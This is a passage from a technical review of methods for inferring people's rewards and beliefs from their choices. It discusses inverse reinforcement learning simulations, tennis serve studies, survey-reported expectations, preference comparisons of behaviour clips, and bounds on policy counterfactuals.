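They tested both on 12 simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. There were six types of agent, each with and without softmax noise: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident about the most likely outcome, underconfident about it, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The researchers scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal plan for it and calculating what share of the best possible true reward that plan would earn.

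On average, the first algorithm scored 89.5 per cent and the second 86.4. The same network scored 79.7 per cent when trained to assume softmax noise and 67.0 when trained to assume optimality. Learning the planner therefore helped, but using a neural network lowered the score by more than learning raised it. An exact planner that assumed near-optimality scored 98.1 per cent on the optimal agent, and it beat both learning algorithms on all five biased agents without noise, even though its assumption was wrong. It failed on some of the noisy agents, scoring only 8.7 per cent on the one that was optimal apart from softmax noise.

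These figures date from 2019, and a better network might close much of the gap to exact planning, but the extra assumption would still be necessary. When Shah and colleagues left out the training on optimal agents, the second algorithm's score fell to 2.6 per cent.

### Predicting behaviour in a new task

A model of error may fit past choices only because it has enough adjustable parts. If it captures how someone actually decides, it should also predict what they do when the task changes. The manager who inspects engines shows how much can depend on this. The three models in the table all imply that the manager replaces 47 per cent of faulty engines in the original task. In the first, attention has a constant price, as in equation (26). In the second, the manager has a fixed amount of attention, as in earlier work by Christopher Sims. The third is ordinary softmax with a distorted reward.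 They predict these shares of faulty engines replaced if the task changes:

| Model | Original task | Payoffs double | Half of all engines are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at a constant price | 47% | 93% | 88% |
| Fixed amount of attention | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Softmax with a distorted reward | 47% | 43% | 47% |

A manager who can increase their attention inspects more carefully when more is at stake, but a manager with a fixed amount of attention cannot. An analyst who applies softmax to the second manager's choices mistakes the inattention for a preference and predicts that higher stakes will strengthen that apparent preference. More observations from the original task could not show whether this prediction is right, but a few weeks with doubled payoffs might.

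Most of the evidence on real people doesn't include such a test. Jacob and colleagues predicted new rounds of the same colour game and new moves in the same kinds of chess game. Hoiles and colleagues report that their estimated rewards predict commenting with 83 per cent accuracy, but they tested this within the categories they had already studied. The chess results suggest that a planning budget changes with the conditions, since the inferred budgets grew when players had more time. To predict slow games from fast ones, an analyst would also need a rule for how the budget depends on the time available.

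Shah and colleagues did change the task, though only in simulation. They kept the rewards where they were, moved the walls, and checked how often each method predicted the agent's next move. For the optimal agent, the results were:

| Method | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
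| Planner learned after training on optimal agents | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned without that training | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted behaviour best inferred a nearly worthless reward, probably because it stored what it learned about the agent in a form that only its own planner could use. The exact planner inferred the best reward but predicted moves little better than guessing among the five options, partly because several moves are often equally good. Success in a new task is therefore good evidence about the reward and the planner together, but it does not show that the analyst has correctly separated the agent's goals from its mistakes.

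## Telling mistaken beliefs from poor optimisation with additional data

A model may correctly predict what people do in a new task but still explain their mistakes wrongly. Rawat and Rust leave open whether people who choose badly hold false beliefs or fail to optimise. Analysts can rarely tell from choices alone, but it is easier if they also know the rewards, ask people what they believe or change what people know.

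Suppose an analyst knows the machine owner's rewards from the earlier example and knows that the true risk of a breakdown is 40 per cent. An owner who knew this and chose well would continue with a running machine 79 per cent of the time, but this one does so 90 per cent of the time. The owner may believe that the risk is only 10 per cent. Or the owner may know the true risk but have a habit of leaving a running machine alone, which adds 0.889 to the log-odds of continuing and which the owner ignores when planning ahead. The table shows what each kind of owner does at first, what they answer if someone asks them about the risk, and what they do after learning the truth:

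| | Optimises well | Follows the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the true risk of 40% | Continues 79% of the time, answers "40%", then stays at 79% | Continues 90% of the time, answers "40%", then stays at 90% |
| Believes the risk is 10% | Continues 90% of the time, answers "10%", then falls to 79% | Continues 96% of the time, answers "10%", then falls to 90% |

An analyst who knows the rewards can tell that an owner who continues 90 per cent of the time is making some mistake, but not which one. Asking the owner about the risk separates the rows, if the owner answers honestly. Telling the owner the true risk separates the columns, if the owner accepts the information, because a false belief can then no longer explain any remaining gap from 79 per cent. If the analyst did not know the rewards, a third explanation would be possible, in which the owner knows the risk, has no such habit and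 gets a reward of 0.62 from continuing.

### Where tennis players serve

In professional tennis, rewards are close to known, because a server presumably wants to win the game. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studied serves by six former world number ones, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. The data come from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record professional matches point by point.

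Anderson and colleagues treat each service game as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the score, whether the server is on a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves, which may matter because of "muscle memory". The server chooses whether to aim at the receiver's left, right or body. What happens next depends on the chance that the serve lands in and, if it does, the chance that the server wins the rally.

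If a server mixes directions optimally, every direction must give the same chance of winning. Otherwise the server should use the best direction more often, until the receiver expects it and the advantage disappears. Andy Murray won 82 per cent of his service games against Djokovic when he opened with a serve to the left, but only 50 per cent when he opened with one to the body. However, Murray seldom serves to the body, so the second figure is based on few games. Anderson and colleagues' statistical model, which pools information across scores, estimates these chances at 74 and 71 per cent.

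Formal tests still rejected equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairs of players examined most closely. For the chance of winning the whole game, the more cautious test, which uses only six scores, rejected equality for six pairs.

They then calculated each server's best strategy by dynamic programming, assuming that the receiver would not adapt. This strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 per cent. Gains this large are possible because small advantages accumulate over a game. Increasing the share of points a player wins from 50 to 55 per cent increases the share of games won from 50 to 62.3 per cent. Anderson and colleagues found significant gains for all 94 combinations of server, receiver and court surface for which they had enough data. They don't advise players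 to adopt these strategies, because receivers would eventually learn to predict them.

Part of the estimated gain could be spurious, because a strategy that always picks the direction with the best estimated chance tends to pick directions whose chances the analyst has overestimated. To allow for this, Anderson and colleagues recalculated the gains with many random draws of the probabilities and still found that players could do significantly better. But they centred the draws on their original estimates, so some of the bias may remain.

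### Whether the evidence shows that players are wrong

Earlier studies mostly found that servers behave as the theory predicts. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. It found that men's win rates conform "remarkably closely to the theory", women's conform somewhat less closely, and higher-ranked players come closer to it than lower-ranked ones.

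Anderson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to muscle memory. The best direction to serve may depend on where the last serves went, and an analyst who averages over those histories would miss this. When they left muscle memory out, they rejected the hypothesis of equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairs.

This makes their result depend on an effect they have little direct evidence for. Players' choices of direction clearly depend on their previous serves. But when Anderson and colleagues tested whether the outcomes of serves also depend on previous serves, they found a significant effect for only two pairs. They suggest that receivers anticipate the effect of muscle memory and cancel it out. If receivers cancel it out completely, though, the server's previous serves create no opportunity to exploit.

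### How the tennis study infers beliefs

To find out why players might serve badly, Anderson and colleagues estimated three versions of a DDC model. The server plans the whole game in the first version, tries only to win the current point in the second, and tries only to win on the current serve in the third. For each version, they looked for beliefs about the outcome probabilities that would make the player's actual serves a good plan.

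The version with full planning usually required implausibly pessimistic beliefs. It could explain Murray's serves against Djokovic only with outcome probabilities under which Murray would win 58 per cent of his service games, but he actually won 72 per cent. The point-by-point version implied the correct 72 per cent. This version had the best balance of fit and simplicity for four of the ten pairs, compared with three for the serve-by-serve version and one for full planning. For the other two pairs, a purely statistical description of the serves did better than all three.

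Given the beliefs that the point-by-point version implies, a tennis player would gain almost nothing by planning more than one point ahead, since winning a point nearly always helps to win the game. Anderson and colleagues therefore conclude that players optimise well but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses.

This conclusion partly follows from the method, which infers beliefs by assuming that players come close to optimising. Beliefs that justify a player's choices always exist. If Nadal thought every serve direction gave him the same chance of winning, any mixture of directions would seem optimal to him, including one he had settled into by habit. So finding beliefs that justify his serves is not evidence that he holds them.

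The estimates have more content than this, because the same probabilities must also fit what happened after each serve. Anderson and colleagues maximise the joint likelihood of serve directions and outcomes, which corresponds to formula (19) with λ = 1. Their "subjective" probabilities are therefore a compromise between those that best explain a player's choices and those that best explain the outcomes.

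Using one set of probabilities to explain both choices and outcomes assumes rational expectations. Anderson and colleagues compared the point-by-point model with a more flexible model that explains choices and outcomes separately. An approximate likelihood ratio test did not reject the point-by-point model at the 5 per cent level for seven of the ten server-receiver pairs, including Nadal serving to Djokovic. For those pairs, the data are compatible with a server who knows the true probabilities and uses them well, one point at a time.

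This is hard to reconcile with the claim that better beliefs would win Nadal another 20 games in every 100. One possible explanation is that the data for two particular players, typically 100 to 200 service games, are too few to estimate the outcome probabilities precisely enough to decide between these accounts. A better test would be to show players the estimated probabilities and see whether they change their serves, as in the machine example.

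### What players say and where they serve

In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, another tennis study, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight players on a university team to point out the best places to aim their serves. An assistant marked these targets with tape. The players then hit 567 serves towards them, and the researchers recorded where the balls landed.

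A serve close to the line is harder to return but more likely to go out, so the best target depends on how accurately a player serves. Sandholtz and colleagues estimated each player's accuracy from the spread of their serves, allowing for balls that hit the net. They combined these estimates with an earlier model of the value of a serve to each spot, and solved for the best targets on first and second serves.

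Each player had four targets and two kinds of serve, giving 64 comparisons. In 57 of them, the stated target was closer to the lines than the centre of the actual serves. The actual serves were centred closer to the lines than the estimated optimum in 44 of the 64, but they were much nearer to the optimum than the stated targets were.

An analyst who assumed that the players act on the beliefs they state would therefore have exaggerated their mistakes. The players may have learned through practice to leave a margin that they don't mention when asked. Or they may have aimed at the tape and tended to miss on the safe side, in which case the gap reflects how they hit the ball rather than what they believe. The players may also have influenced each other, since some were present while others chose their targets.

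### Learning beliefs from several known tasks

A false belief should affect every decision it is relevant to. Suppose a company offers the machine owner a warranty that pays one unit next month if the machine breaks. Leaving the random shocks aside, an owner who believes the risk is 10 per cent would pay up to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for it, while one who knows it is 40 per cent would pay up to 0.38. A habit of leaving running machines alone has no obvious effect on this decision.

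Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) apply this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to people controlling machines, who may misunderstand what the controls do. They first watch a person perform tasks with known rewards and look for the internal model b that makes the person's actions most likely under equations (1) to (3). Each task has its own Q, but all the tasks share the same b. They then use b to infer what the person wants in a new task.

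The method can fail badly when it has data from only one task. If the person is trying to reach a target, an internal model in which every action leads straight to the target might explain whatever they do. A second task with a different target makes this explanation less plausible, because the same action can't lead straight to both.

Each task supplies far fewer choice probabilities than there are unknowns in unrestricted beliefs, so the analyst needs at least |A|(|S| − 1)/(|A| − 1) tasks, even when β and σ are known. A problem the size of Harold Zurcher's would need at least 178 tasks, each with a different reward function.

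Reddy and colleagues reduce this number by restricting the beliefs. One restriction assumes that a person may confuse the effects of different actions but expects only results that some available action could produce. This covers a pilot who has mixed up the left and right thrusters, but it may not cover one who underestimates how long a spacecraft keeps drifting, if no thruster could stop the craft as quickly as the pilot expects.

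In a simulated grid, an IRL method inferred accurate rewards from agents with false beliefs when it used the learned internal model, but failed when it assumed that their beliefs were correct. Reddy and colleagues also tested their approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players must land a spacecraft between two flags. The learned model explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did.

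They then used it to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the system inferred where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action most likely to take it there. This did not require knowing the player's goal.

Reddy and colleagues share Anderson and colleagues' assumption that people choose nearly optimally given what they believe. This assumption is easier to defend with several tasks, because explaining a habit specific to one task would require a false belief that behaviour in the other tasks would probably contradict. But a mistake that people make in every task can still look like a belief. For example, someone who never plans more than a few steps ahead might seem to think that actions have no distant effects. The method also assumes that people's internal model stays fixed, so it suits beginners less well than people with some practice who still find the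 controls unintuitive.

### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set both the payoffs and the true probabilities. Suppose a subject earns a prize for correctly guessing which of two urns a sample of balls came from. The odds are initially 3 to 1 in favour of urn B. A ball drawn from A is twice as likely to be red as one drawn from B, and a ball drawn from B is twice as likely to be blue as one drawn from A. By Bayes' rule, each red ball doubles the odds in favour of A and each blue ball halves them. The subject should therefore guess A only if the sample has at least two more red balls than blue.

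A simple model of mistaken beliefs gives the wrong weights to the initial odds and the sample:

(32) believed log-odds of A = w₀ × log(initial odds of A) + w₁ × log(likelihood ratio of the sample).

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. Someone with w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 1 acts as if the initial odds were only √3 to 1 (about 1.7 to 1) in favour of B, so they guess A as soon as there is one more red ball than blue. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and they call the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to the sample, conservatism.

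Random errors, by contrast, make the subject's choices less consistent on both sides of the point where A becomes the more likely guess, but they don't move that point. An experimenter can therefore learn about the ratio w₀/w₁ from where a subject switches, and about random error from how sharply they switch. However, a subject who underweights the initial odds and the sample in the same proportion still switches at the right point, so this mistake is hard to tell from random error using choices alone.

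According to Rawat and Rust, Mu and colleagues showed in *Who is More Bayesian: Humans or ChatGPT?* (2025) that human subjects' poor choices in laboratory experiments come from beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule. But the distinction between beliefs and optimisation is less clear here than in the machine example. A subject who guesses A whenever there are more red balls than blue may have neglected the initial odds when forming a belief, or may have followed a simple rule without forming any belief about the probability. Asking subjects for a probability as well as a guess would help distinguish the two explanations.

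Even if the subject did form a belief, it may be wrong because of poor calculation. The experimenter has already told the subject everything needed to work out the answer, so repeating the facts might not help, but stating the final probability might. It makes sense to treat the error as a false belief when predicting choices, because it enters the model through b, but whether someone lacks facts or cannot combine them matters when deciding how to help them.

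### Asking people what they expect

To resolve the ambiguity between preferences and expectations, Manski recommended asking people directly for their expectations, expressed as probabilities. Surveys in Italy, Spain, Denmark and the United States now ask about future income in this way. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (Bonhomme and Denis, 2023) describes many uses of such data. For example, Hurd, Smith and Zissimopoulos studied how people's estimates of their own chances of survival affect when they retire, and Van der Klaauw and Wolpin, among others, have combined reported beliefs with a structural model.

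An analyst who uses reported beliefs does not need to assume rational expectations, but still assumes that people optimise. If the analyst also knows the rewards, they can use the reports to test that assumption separately. An owner who reports a risk of 10 per cent should continue 90 per cent of the time, so a rate of 96 per cent would suggest a mistake other than a wrong belief.

Reported expectations can also be used to test rational expectations without data on choices. If people's expectations about their earnings are rational, what they earn equals what they expected plus an error that averages zero at every level of expected earnings. Actual earnings must therefore have the same mean as expected earnings and at least as much spread. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel based a test on this condition in 2021. It needs only the two distributions, so the expectations and the earnings can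 come from different surveys. The test rejected rational expectations about future earnings, even though people's expectations were about right on average.

The test can miss large errors. Suppose half of a group expect to earn $40,000 and get $60,000, while the other half expect $60,000 and get $40,000. Everyone is wrong by $20,000, but the distributions of expected and actual earnings are identical, so the group passes. An analyst who could match each person's expectation with their earnings would see the errors.

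A test can also wrongly reject rational expectations if something unexpected affects everyone. If a recession begins just after a survey, people who judged the risks correctly will all appear too optimistic. Data from many years would reduce this problem, but asking more people in the same year would not.

### Rounding and unreliable answers

People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability. If the machine owner rounds to the nearest ten and reports a risk of 10 per cent, the owner's actual belief could be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. By equation (6), the reward for continuing could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.24. That is a wide range for a reward of 0.163, but much narrower than the range of 0.01 to 1.54 that is consistent with the choices without data on beliefs.

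Rounding can also make reported expectations more spread out than people's real ones, so people with accurate expectations can fail a test based on spread. Bonhomme and Denis deal with coarse answers by assuming that each person's beliefs follow a distribution with only a few parameters, which they estimate from the answers. This fills in details the survey leaves out, but the result depends on the assumed form of the distribution.

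Errors in a consistent direction are harder to correct. If people describe bolder plans than they carry out, as the university tennis players did, more detailed questions won't necessarily bring their answers closer to the beliefs they act on. Comparing answers with behaviour can reveal a discrepancy, but if the rewards are unknown, the analyst can't tell whether it comes from inaccurate answers, poor optimisation or an incorrect reward.

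### Predicting the effects of a tax from reported beliefs

Bonhomme and Denis use reported beliefs to predict how people will respond to a policy, without estimating their rewards. In their main example, a household's consumption c depends on its income x, its beliefs b about next year's income, and other factors z such as savings. A tax changes income to x′ and may also change beliefs to b′. The total effect has two parts:

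(33) c(x′,b′,z) − c(x,b,z) = [c(x′,b,z) − c(x,b,z)] + [c(x′,b′,z) − c(x′,b,z)].

The first part is the effect of having less income now, and the second is the effect of expecting less in future. Suppose that a 1 per cent fall in current income reduces consumption by 0.2 per cent, while a 1 per cent fall in expected income reduces it by another 0.6 per cent. A 10 per cent tax for one year would reduce consumption by about 2 per cent, and a permanent one by about 8 per cent. If current and expected income had always moved together, an analyst who left out beliefs would predict a fall of 8 per cent in both cases.

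Bonhomme and Denis applied this method to an Italian survey that asks households about the probabilities of different future incomes. They considered temporary and permanent tax increases and a change in how steeply tax rates rise with income. Households with the same current income consumed different amounts depending on what they expected to earn, and these expectations affected the predicted effects of the tax changes.

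The method does not assume that households' beliefs are correct. Bonhomme and Denis justify it with a model of households that optimise, but the calculation requires only a stable relationship between income, beliefs and consumption. To control for differences in preferences, they compare the same household at different times. This requires the household's beliefs to change over time while its preferences stay the same.

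The analyst still has to specify how the tax would change beliefs. The usual calculation lowers everyone's expected income by the amount of the tax, which assumes that households have heard about it and expect it to last. If they expect the next government to repeal it, a permanent tax will affect them more like a temporary one. The method also assumes that the tax doesn't alter how people revise their beliefs later. Bonhomme and Denis note that survey questions about income several years ahead would let analysts relax this assumption, but few surveys include them.

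### Comparing short clips of behaviour

People can also reveal their goals by judging someone else's behaviour. AI developers often show people two short clips of what a system did and ask which they prefer. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies how to learn a reward from these answers when people are wrong about what would happen after a clip ends.

They compare three ways in which a person might score a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T:

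- The partial return, Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ), adds up the rewards within the clip and ignores the future.
- The cumulative advantage, Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)], measures how close each action was to the best one available. An analyst who uses this score to infer the reward has to assume that the person knows the environment.
- The bootstrapped return, Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(s_T), adds the value that the person places on the situation at the end of the clip. This value can be wrong.

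In their example, a robot on a grid should reach the treasure as quickly as possible. In one clip it takes one step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, may prefer the first clip. An analyst using cumulative advantage would conclude that the person likes the left edge itself, whereas one using the bootstrapped return would conclude that the person places a high value on being there, which is consistent with believing that it leads to the treasure.

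The bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs because beliefs affect only its final term. The clips show what happened before that. If two clips end in the same state, the final term is the same for both, and the person's preference between them depends only on the rewards within the clips. Comparisons between clips that end in different states then reveal V.

The clips' starting states therefore matter. Suppose transitions are deterministic and both clips in every pair start from the same state. Adding h(s') − h(s) to the reward for each step and subtracting h from V would leave every comparison unchanged, because the changes sum to −h(s₀) for both clips. This is reward shaping again, and the analyst needs pairs with different starting states to rule it out.

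Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works if people prefer whichever clip they imagine leads to the better future. Some combination of r and V then explains all their comparisons, and the r in any such combination ranks possible futures as they would. People can be wrong about both the environment and how the system will behave, so the result does not require them to have rational expectations or to expect optimal behaviour.

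It does require the person to imagine the future in a consistent way and to add up the rewards correctly. Someone who judges a clip by its best moment violates this condition. The person must also believe that what happens in a clip has no permanent effect on how often the system visits each state. This excludes someone who thinks one clip ends in permanent success and the other in permanent failure.

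The bootstrapped return is a relatively safe choice when the analyst doesn't know how people judge clips, because it still recovers a suitable reward if people ignore the future. An analyst who assumes the partial return will treat expectations as rewards if people do consider the future. Marklund and Van Roy cite earlier experiments by Christiano and colleagues in which rewards learned under the partial return assumption reflected what people expected to happen later.

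### What a successful forecast can show

Field experiments let researchers test a whole model against behaviour they did not use to estimate it. Todd and Wolpin did this in 2006 with a programme in Mexico that paid families to keep their children in school. Rawat and Rust report that a model estimated from the control group accurately predicted how families who received the payments would change their behaviour. They report a similar success for Lee, Sudhir and Wang's model of readers of serialised fiction.

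These results are good evidence that the models can predict responses to similar policies. But a forecast tests an assumption only if a model without that assumption would have predicted something different. The machine owner who continues 90 per cent of the time shows how this depends on the experiment. Suppose that the true risk of a breakdown is 40 per cent, and that a researcher pays the owner an extra 0.3 units for continuing with a running machine, either for one month or permanently, or else tells the owner the true risk. Three explanations of the owner's behaviour predict these rates of continuing:

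| Explanation | One-month payment | Permanent payment | Learning the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 10%, optimises, reward of 0.16 | 92.4% | 97.8% | 78.7% |
| Knows the risk, optimises, reward of 0.62 | 92.4% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Knows the risk, follows the habit, reward of 0.16 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 90.0% |

The one-month payment cannot distinguish between the explanations. It adds 0.3 to the log-odds of continuing and leaves the future unchanged, so every model that fits the original choices makes the same prediction. A permanent payment is more informative, because an owner who expects the machine to last also expects to collect the payment for longer, but telling the second explanation from the third would still take a very large experiment. Information about the risk clearly identifies the owner with the false belief, but it does not separate the other two explanations.

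School payments fall between the one-month and permanent payments, because they raise the immediate reward for attending school and families may expect them to continue for several years. Suppose parents underestimate how much schooling raises later earnings. An analyst who assumes rational expectations would interpret their reluctance to keep children in school as a dislike of schooling. The analyst's model might still predict their response to the payments well, but it could fail badly at predicting what they would do if someone told them how earnings differ by schooling.

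## Predictions that hold when the assumptions are in doubt

An analyst who cannot tell whether people hold false beliefs or optimise badly may still be able to predict what they would do under a new policy. The prediction is safe if every explanation that fits the data implies the same response. If the implied responses differ, the analyst can report their range.

### Policy changes with only one possible answer

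In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) call a counterfactual identified if every reward function that fits the observed choices predicts the same new behaviour. Under the standard assumptions, those reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping. A counterfactual is therefore identified if shaping that had no effect on choices before the policy change also has none after it.

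Suppose the policy multiplies each reward by λ(s,a), adds a known amount g(s,a) and changes the transition probabilities from p to p̃. Translated into the language of shaping, the condition is that for every function h there must be another function h̃ such that

(34) λ(s,a) [β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s)] = β Σₛ' p̃(s'|s,a) h̃(s') − h̃(s)

for every state and action. The analyst can check this from the transition probabilities without estimating the reward. The amount g does not appear in it at all, so a policy that only adds known amounts always passes, with h̃ equal to h.

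Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10. The discount factor is 0.95. The analyst knows the firm's operating profits but not these three amounts, and cannot recover all three from the firm's choices. To see why, suppose a loan pays the firm 9.5 on entry, charges 0.5 in every later period that it stays, and requires 10 when it leaves. The loan has a present value of zero at the firm's discount factor, so it changes no decision.

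Researchers usually choose one reward function by setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Setting the scrap value to zero amounts to adding this loan to the true reward, and gives an entry cost of −0.5. Setting the fixed cost to zero amounts to adding the reverse of the loan eleven times, and gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both reward functions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly.

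Now compare a subsidy of 0.9 for entering with a 10 per cent cut in the entry cost. For the real firm these are the same policy, but only the first has an identified effect:

| | Before the policy | Subsidy of 0.9, either restriction | 10% cut, scrap value set to zero | 10% cut, fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firm enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Existing firm stays when demand is medium | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

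The subsidy makes firms more willing both to enter and to leave, since coming back is cheaper. An analyst who set the scrap value to zero would treat the 10 per cent cut as a small tax and wrongly predict that firms would be less willing to do either. An analyst who set the fixed cost to zero would treat it as a subsidy of more than 11.

Only three kinds of change to rewards have effects that are identified whatever the transition probabilities: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and adding the same constant to every reward. The effect of removing an option is also identified if the remaining options still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. The effect of changing the transition probabilities usually is not identified. An exception is a change in how demand moves, provided the analyst knows how demand affects profits and firms cannot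 influence demand.

In his own counterfactual, Rust varied the replacement cost to trace out a demand curve for engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a percentage change in this cost fails the condition if the cost may vary with mileage, as it would if old engines had a resale value. Rust's prediction therefore relies on his assumption that replacement costs the same at any mileage.

They also tested the distinction on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. One version of their model assumed that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost, and the other used land prices to avoid this assumption. Both versions gave exactly the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But their predictions differed for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, which raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of an estimated difference between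 switching costs. The first version predicted more cropland and the second predicted less.

### The beliefs behind an identified prediction

These results don't require the analyst to know the reward, but they still assume rational expectations. Kalouptsidi and colleagues put the transition probabilities estimated from the data into the agent's Bellman equation, both before and after the policy. An analyst who knew the agent's beliefs could use those instead, with the same algebra. An analyst who wrongly assumes correct beliefs can predict wrongly even when the addition to the reward is known, as the example of the permanent payment to the machine owner showed. The prediction for the one-month payment avoided this problem, but it still requires choices to respond to current rewards through the softmax formula, with a known σ.

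Most policies that governments care about last longer than that. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies how much can still be learned from the data about the outcome when a counterfactual has no single answer. The same approach can be used when beliefs are in doubt.

### Allowing beliefs to differ from the estimates

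The analyst first decides how far the agent's beliefs b may be from the estimated probabilities p. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the analyst allows any beliefs for which

(35) Σₛ' b(s'|s,a) log[b(s'|s,a)/p(s'|s,a)] ≤ δ.

For each permitted b, equation (6) gives a reward that fits the observed choices. The analyst then solves for behaviour under the new policy and reports the lowest and highest predictions.

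For the machine owner who continues 90 per cent of the time, when the true risk of a breakdown is 40 per cent, the ranges are:

| δ | Permitted beliefs about the risk | Continues after a permanent payment of 0.3 | Continues after learning the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 33% to 47% | 94.0% to 94.9% | 87.9% to 91.8% |
| 0.1 | 19% to 62% | 93.4% to 96.3% | 82.7% to 94.9% |

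The same choice data can support a firm conclusion about one policy and almost none about another. The payment makes the owner continue more often under every belief in the table, and the prediction stays between 92.4 and 99.8 per cent even with no limit on beliefs. Learning the truth could make the owner continue more or less often, since the owner may have been too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the prediction becomes less informative as δ grows.

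The analyst can try every value of a single unknown belief, but larger problems need a better way to search. Two recent methods provide this for other uncertain parts of the model, namely the hidden shocks and how unobserved variables change.

### Bounds when the shocks may not be Gumbel

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2023) keeps the analyst's assumptions about the agent's optimisation and its beliefs about observed states, but lets the distribution of the hidden shocks vary around the assumed one. This matters because analysts use the Gumbel distribution mostly for convenience and cannot tell from the data whether it is right.

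The estimator has two layers. For a given set of rewards and values, the inner layer finds the shock distribution within distance δ that makes the counterfactual as small or as large as possible. The distribution must reproduce the observed choice probabilities and satisfy the Bellman equations before and after the policy. Convex duality turns this search over infinitely many distributions into one over a fixed number of Lagrange multipliers, whatever the value of δ. The outer layer repeats this for different rewards and values and keeps the smallest and largest counterfactuals.

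In the 2021 version of the paper, Christensen and Connault applied the method to Rust's buses. They asked how much better off Zurcher would be, on average, if maintenance became 10 per cent cheaper. With Gumbel shocks, the average gain is about 73 units. It ranges from 44.6 to 105.4 with δ = 0.01, and from near zero to 160.5 with δ = 1.

The value δ = 0.01 allows very little change in the shocks. Christensen and Connault plotted the distributions that produce the two ends of the range, and the distribution of the difference between the two shocks looks almost the same as under the Gumbel assumption. But the inferred replacement cost is 7.3 at the lower end and 13.4 at the upper end, compared with 10.2 in the standard model. The maintenance cost varies proportionally more, and a 10 per cent saving is worth more when maintenance is expensive.

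This method covers one kind of doubt about the choice rule in equation (3). It does not cover someone who misjudges mileage or fails to plan, because it still assumes that Zurcher knows the transition probabilities and takes the best action after seeing his shocks.

### Bounds when hidden variables persist

Standard models also assume that hidden shocks in different periods are unrelated. Economists who allow hidden variables to persist usually assume that next period's value is a linear function of this period's plus noise. Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, asks how much the results depend on that assumption.

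The perturbation set contains joint distributions of today's and tomorrow's hidden variables within a KL distance δ of the assumed one. Both days must keep the same marginal distribution, so the process stays stationary. The set allows nonlinear movements, such as a product's quality falling suddenly after a long stable period, without changing how common each quality level is in the long run. As before, the model must fit the data and satisfy the Bellman equation. The stationarity condition makes the search harder, but combined with the KL distance it takes the form of an optimal transport problem, which a fast standard algorithm can solve.

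Chen suggests choosing δ by increasing it until the bounds stop widening, by using the distance to a rival model, or by finding the smallest value that would change the conclusion.

In a model of demand for new cars, the estimated response to prices depended little on the assumption, changing by at most 6.20 per cent in France and 15.24 per cent in Germany. The benefit to consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars depended on it much more, changing by up to about 25 per cent in France and the United Kingdom, and by up to 102.75 per cent in Germany. The benefit was still positive in the worst case, at $309 million in Germany, $1,243 million in France and $2,584 million in the United Kingdom. In a model of New York taxi drivers, the estimated response of labour supply to pay changed by up to 76.83 per cent for weekday drivers.

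Buyers in the model plan using the same process that generates actual outcomes, so perturbing it changes both what they expect and what happens. Chen therefore relaxes what the analyst is assumed to know about the hidden variables, but buyers' expectations still match the actual process. Modelling a buyer with a false belief would require one process for expectations and another for what happens.

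### A learner in a different environment

IRL researchers often want a policy that performs well, and for them robustness means limiting the loss in reward. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021), by Luca Viano and colleagues, considers a learner whose environment differs from the demonstrator's. Suppose a person demonstrates driving on an icy road, sometimes sliding into the kerb, and a robot must learn to drive on a dry road. A robot trained by maximum causal entropy IRL to match the demonstrations would have to hit the kerb as often as the person did, and the inferred reward would have to make this worthwhile.

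Viano and colleagues first bound how much reward the learner can lose from such a mismatch. The bound is proportional to the largest reward, to the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, and to β/(1 − β)². With β = 0.95, the last factor is 380. If rewards are at most 1 in size and the probabilities differ by 0.01 in total, the learner loses at most 3.8, while no policy can earn more than 20.

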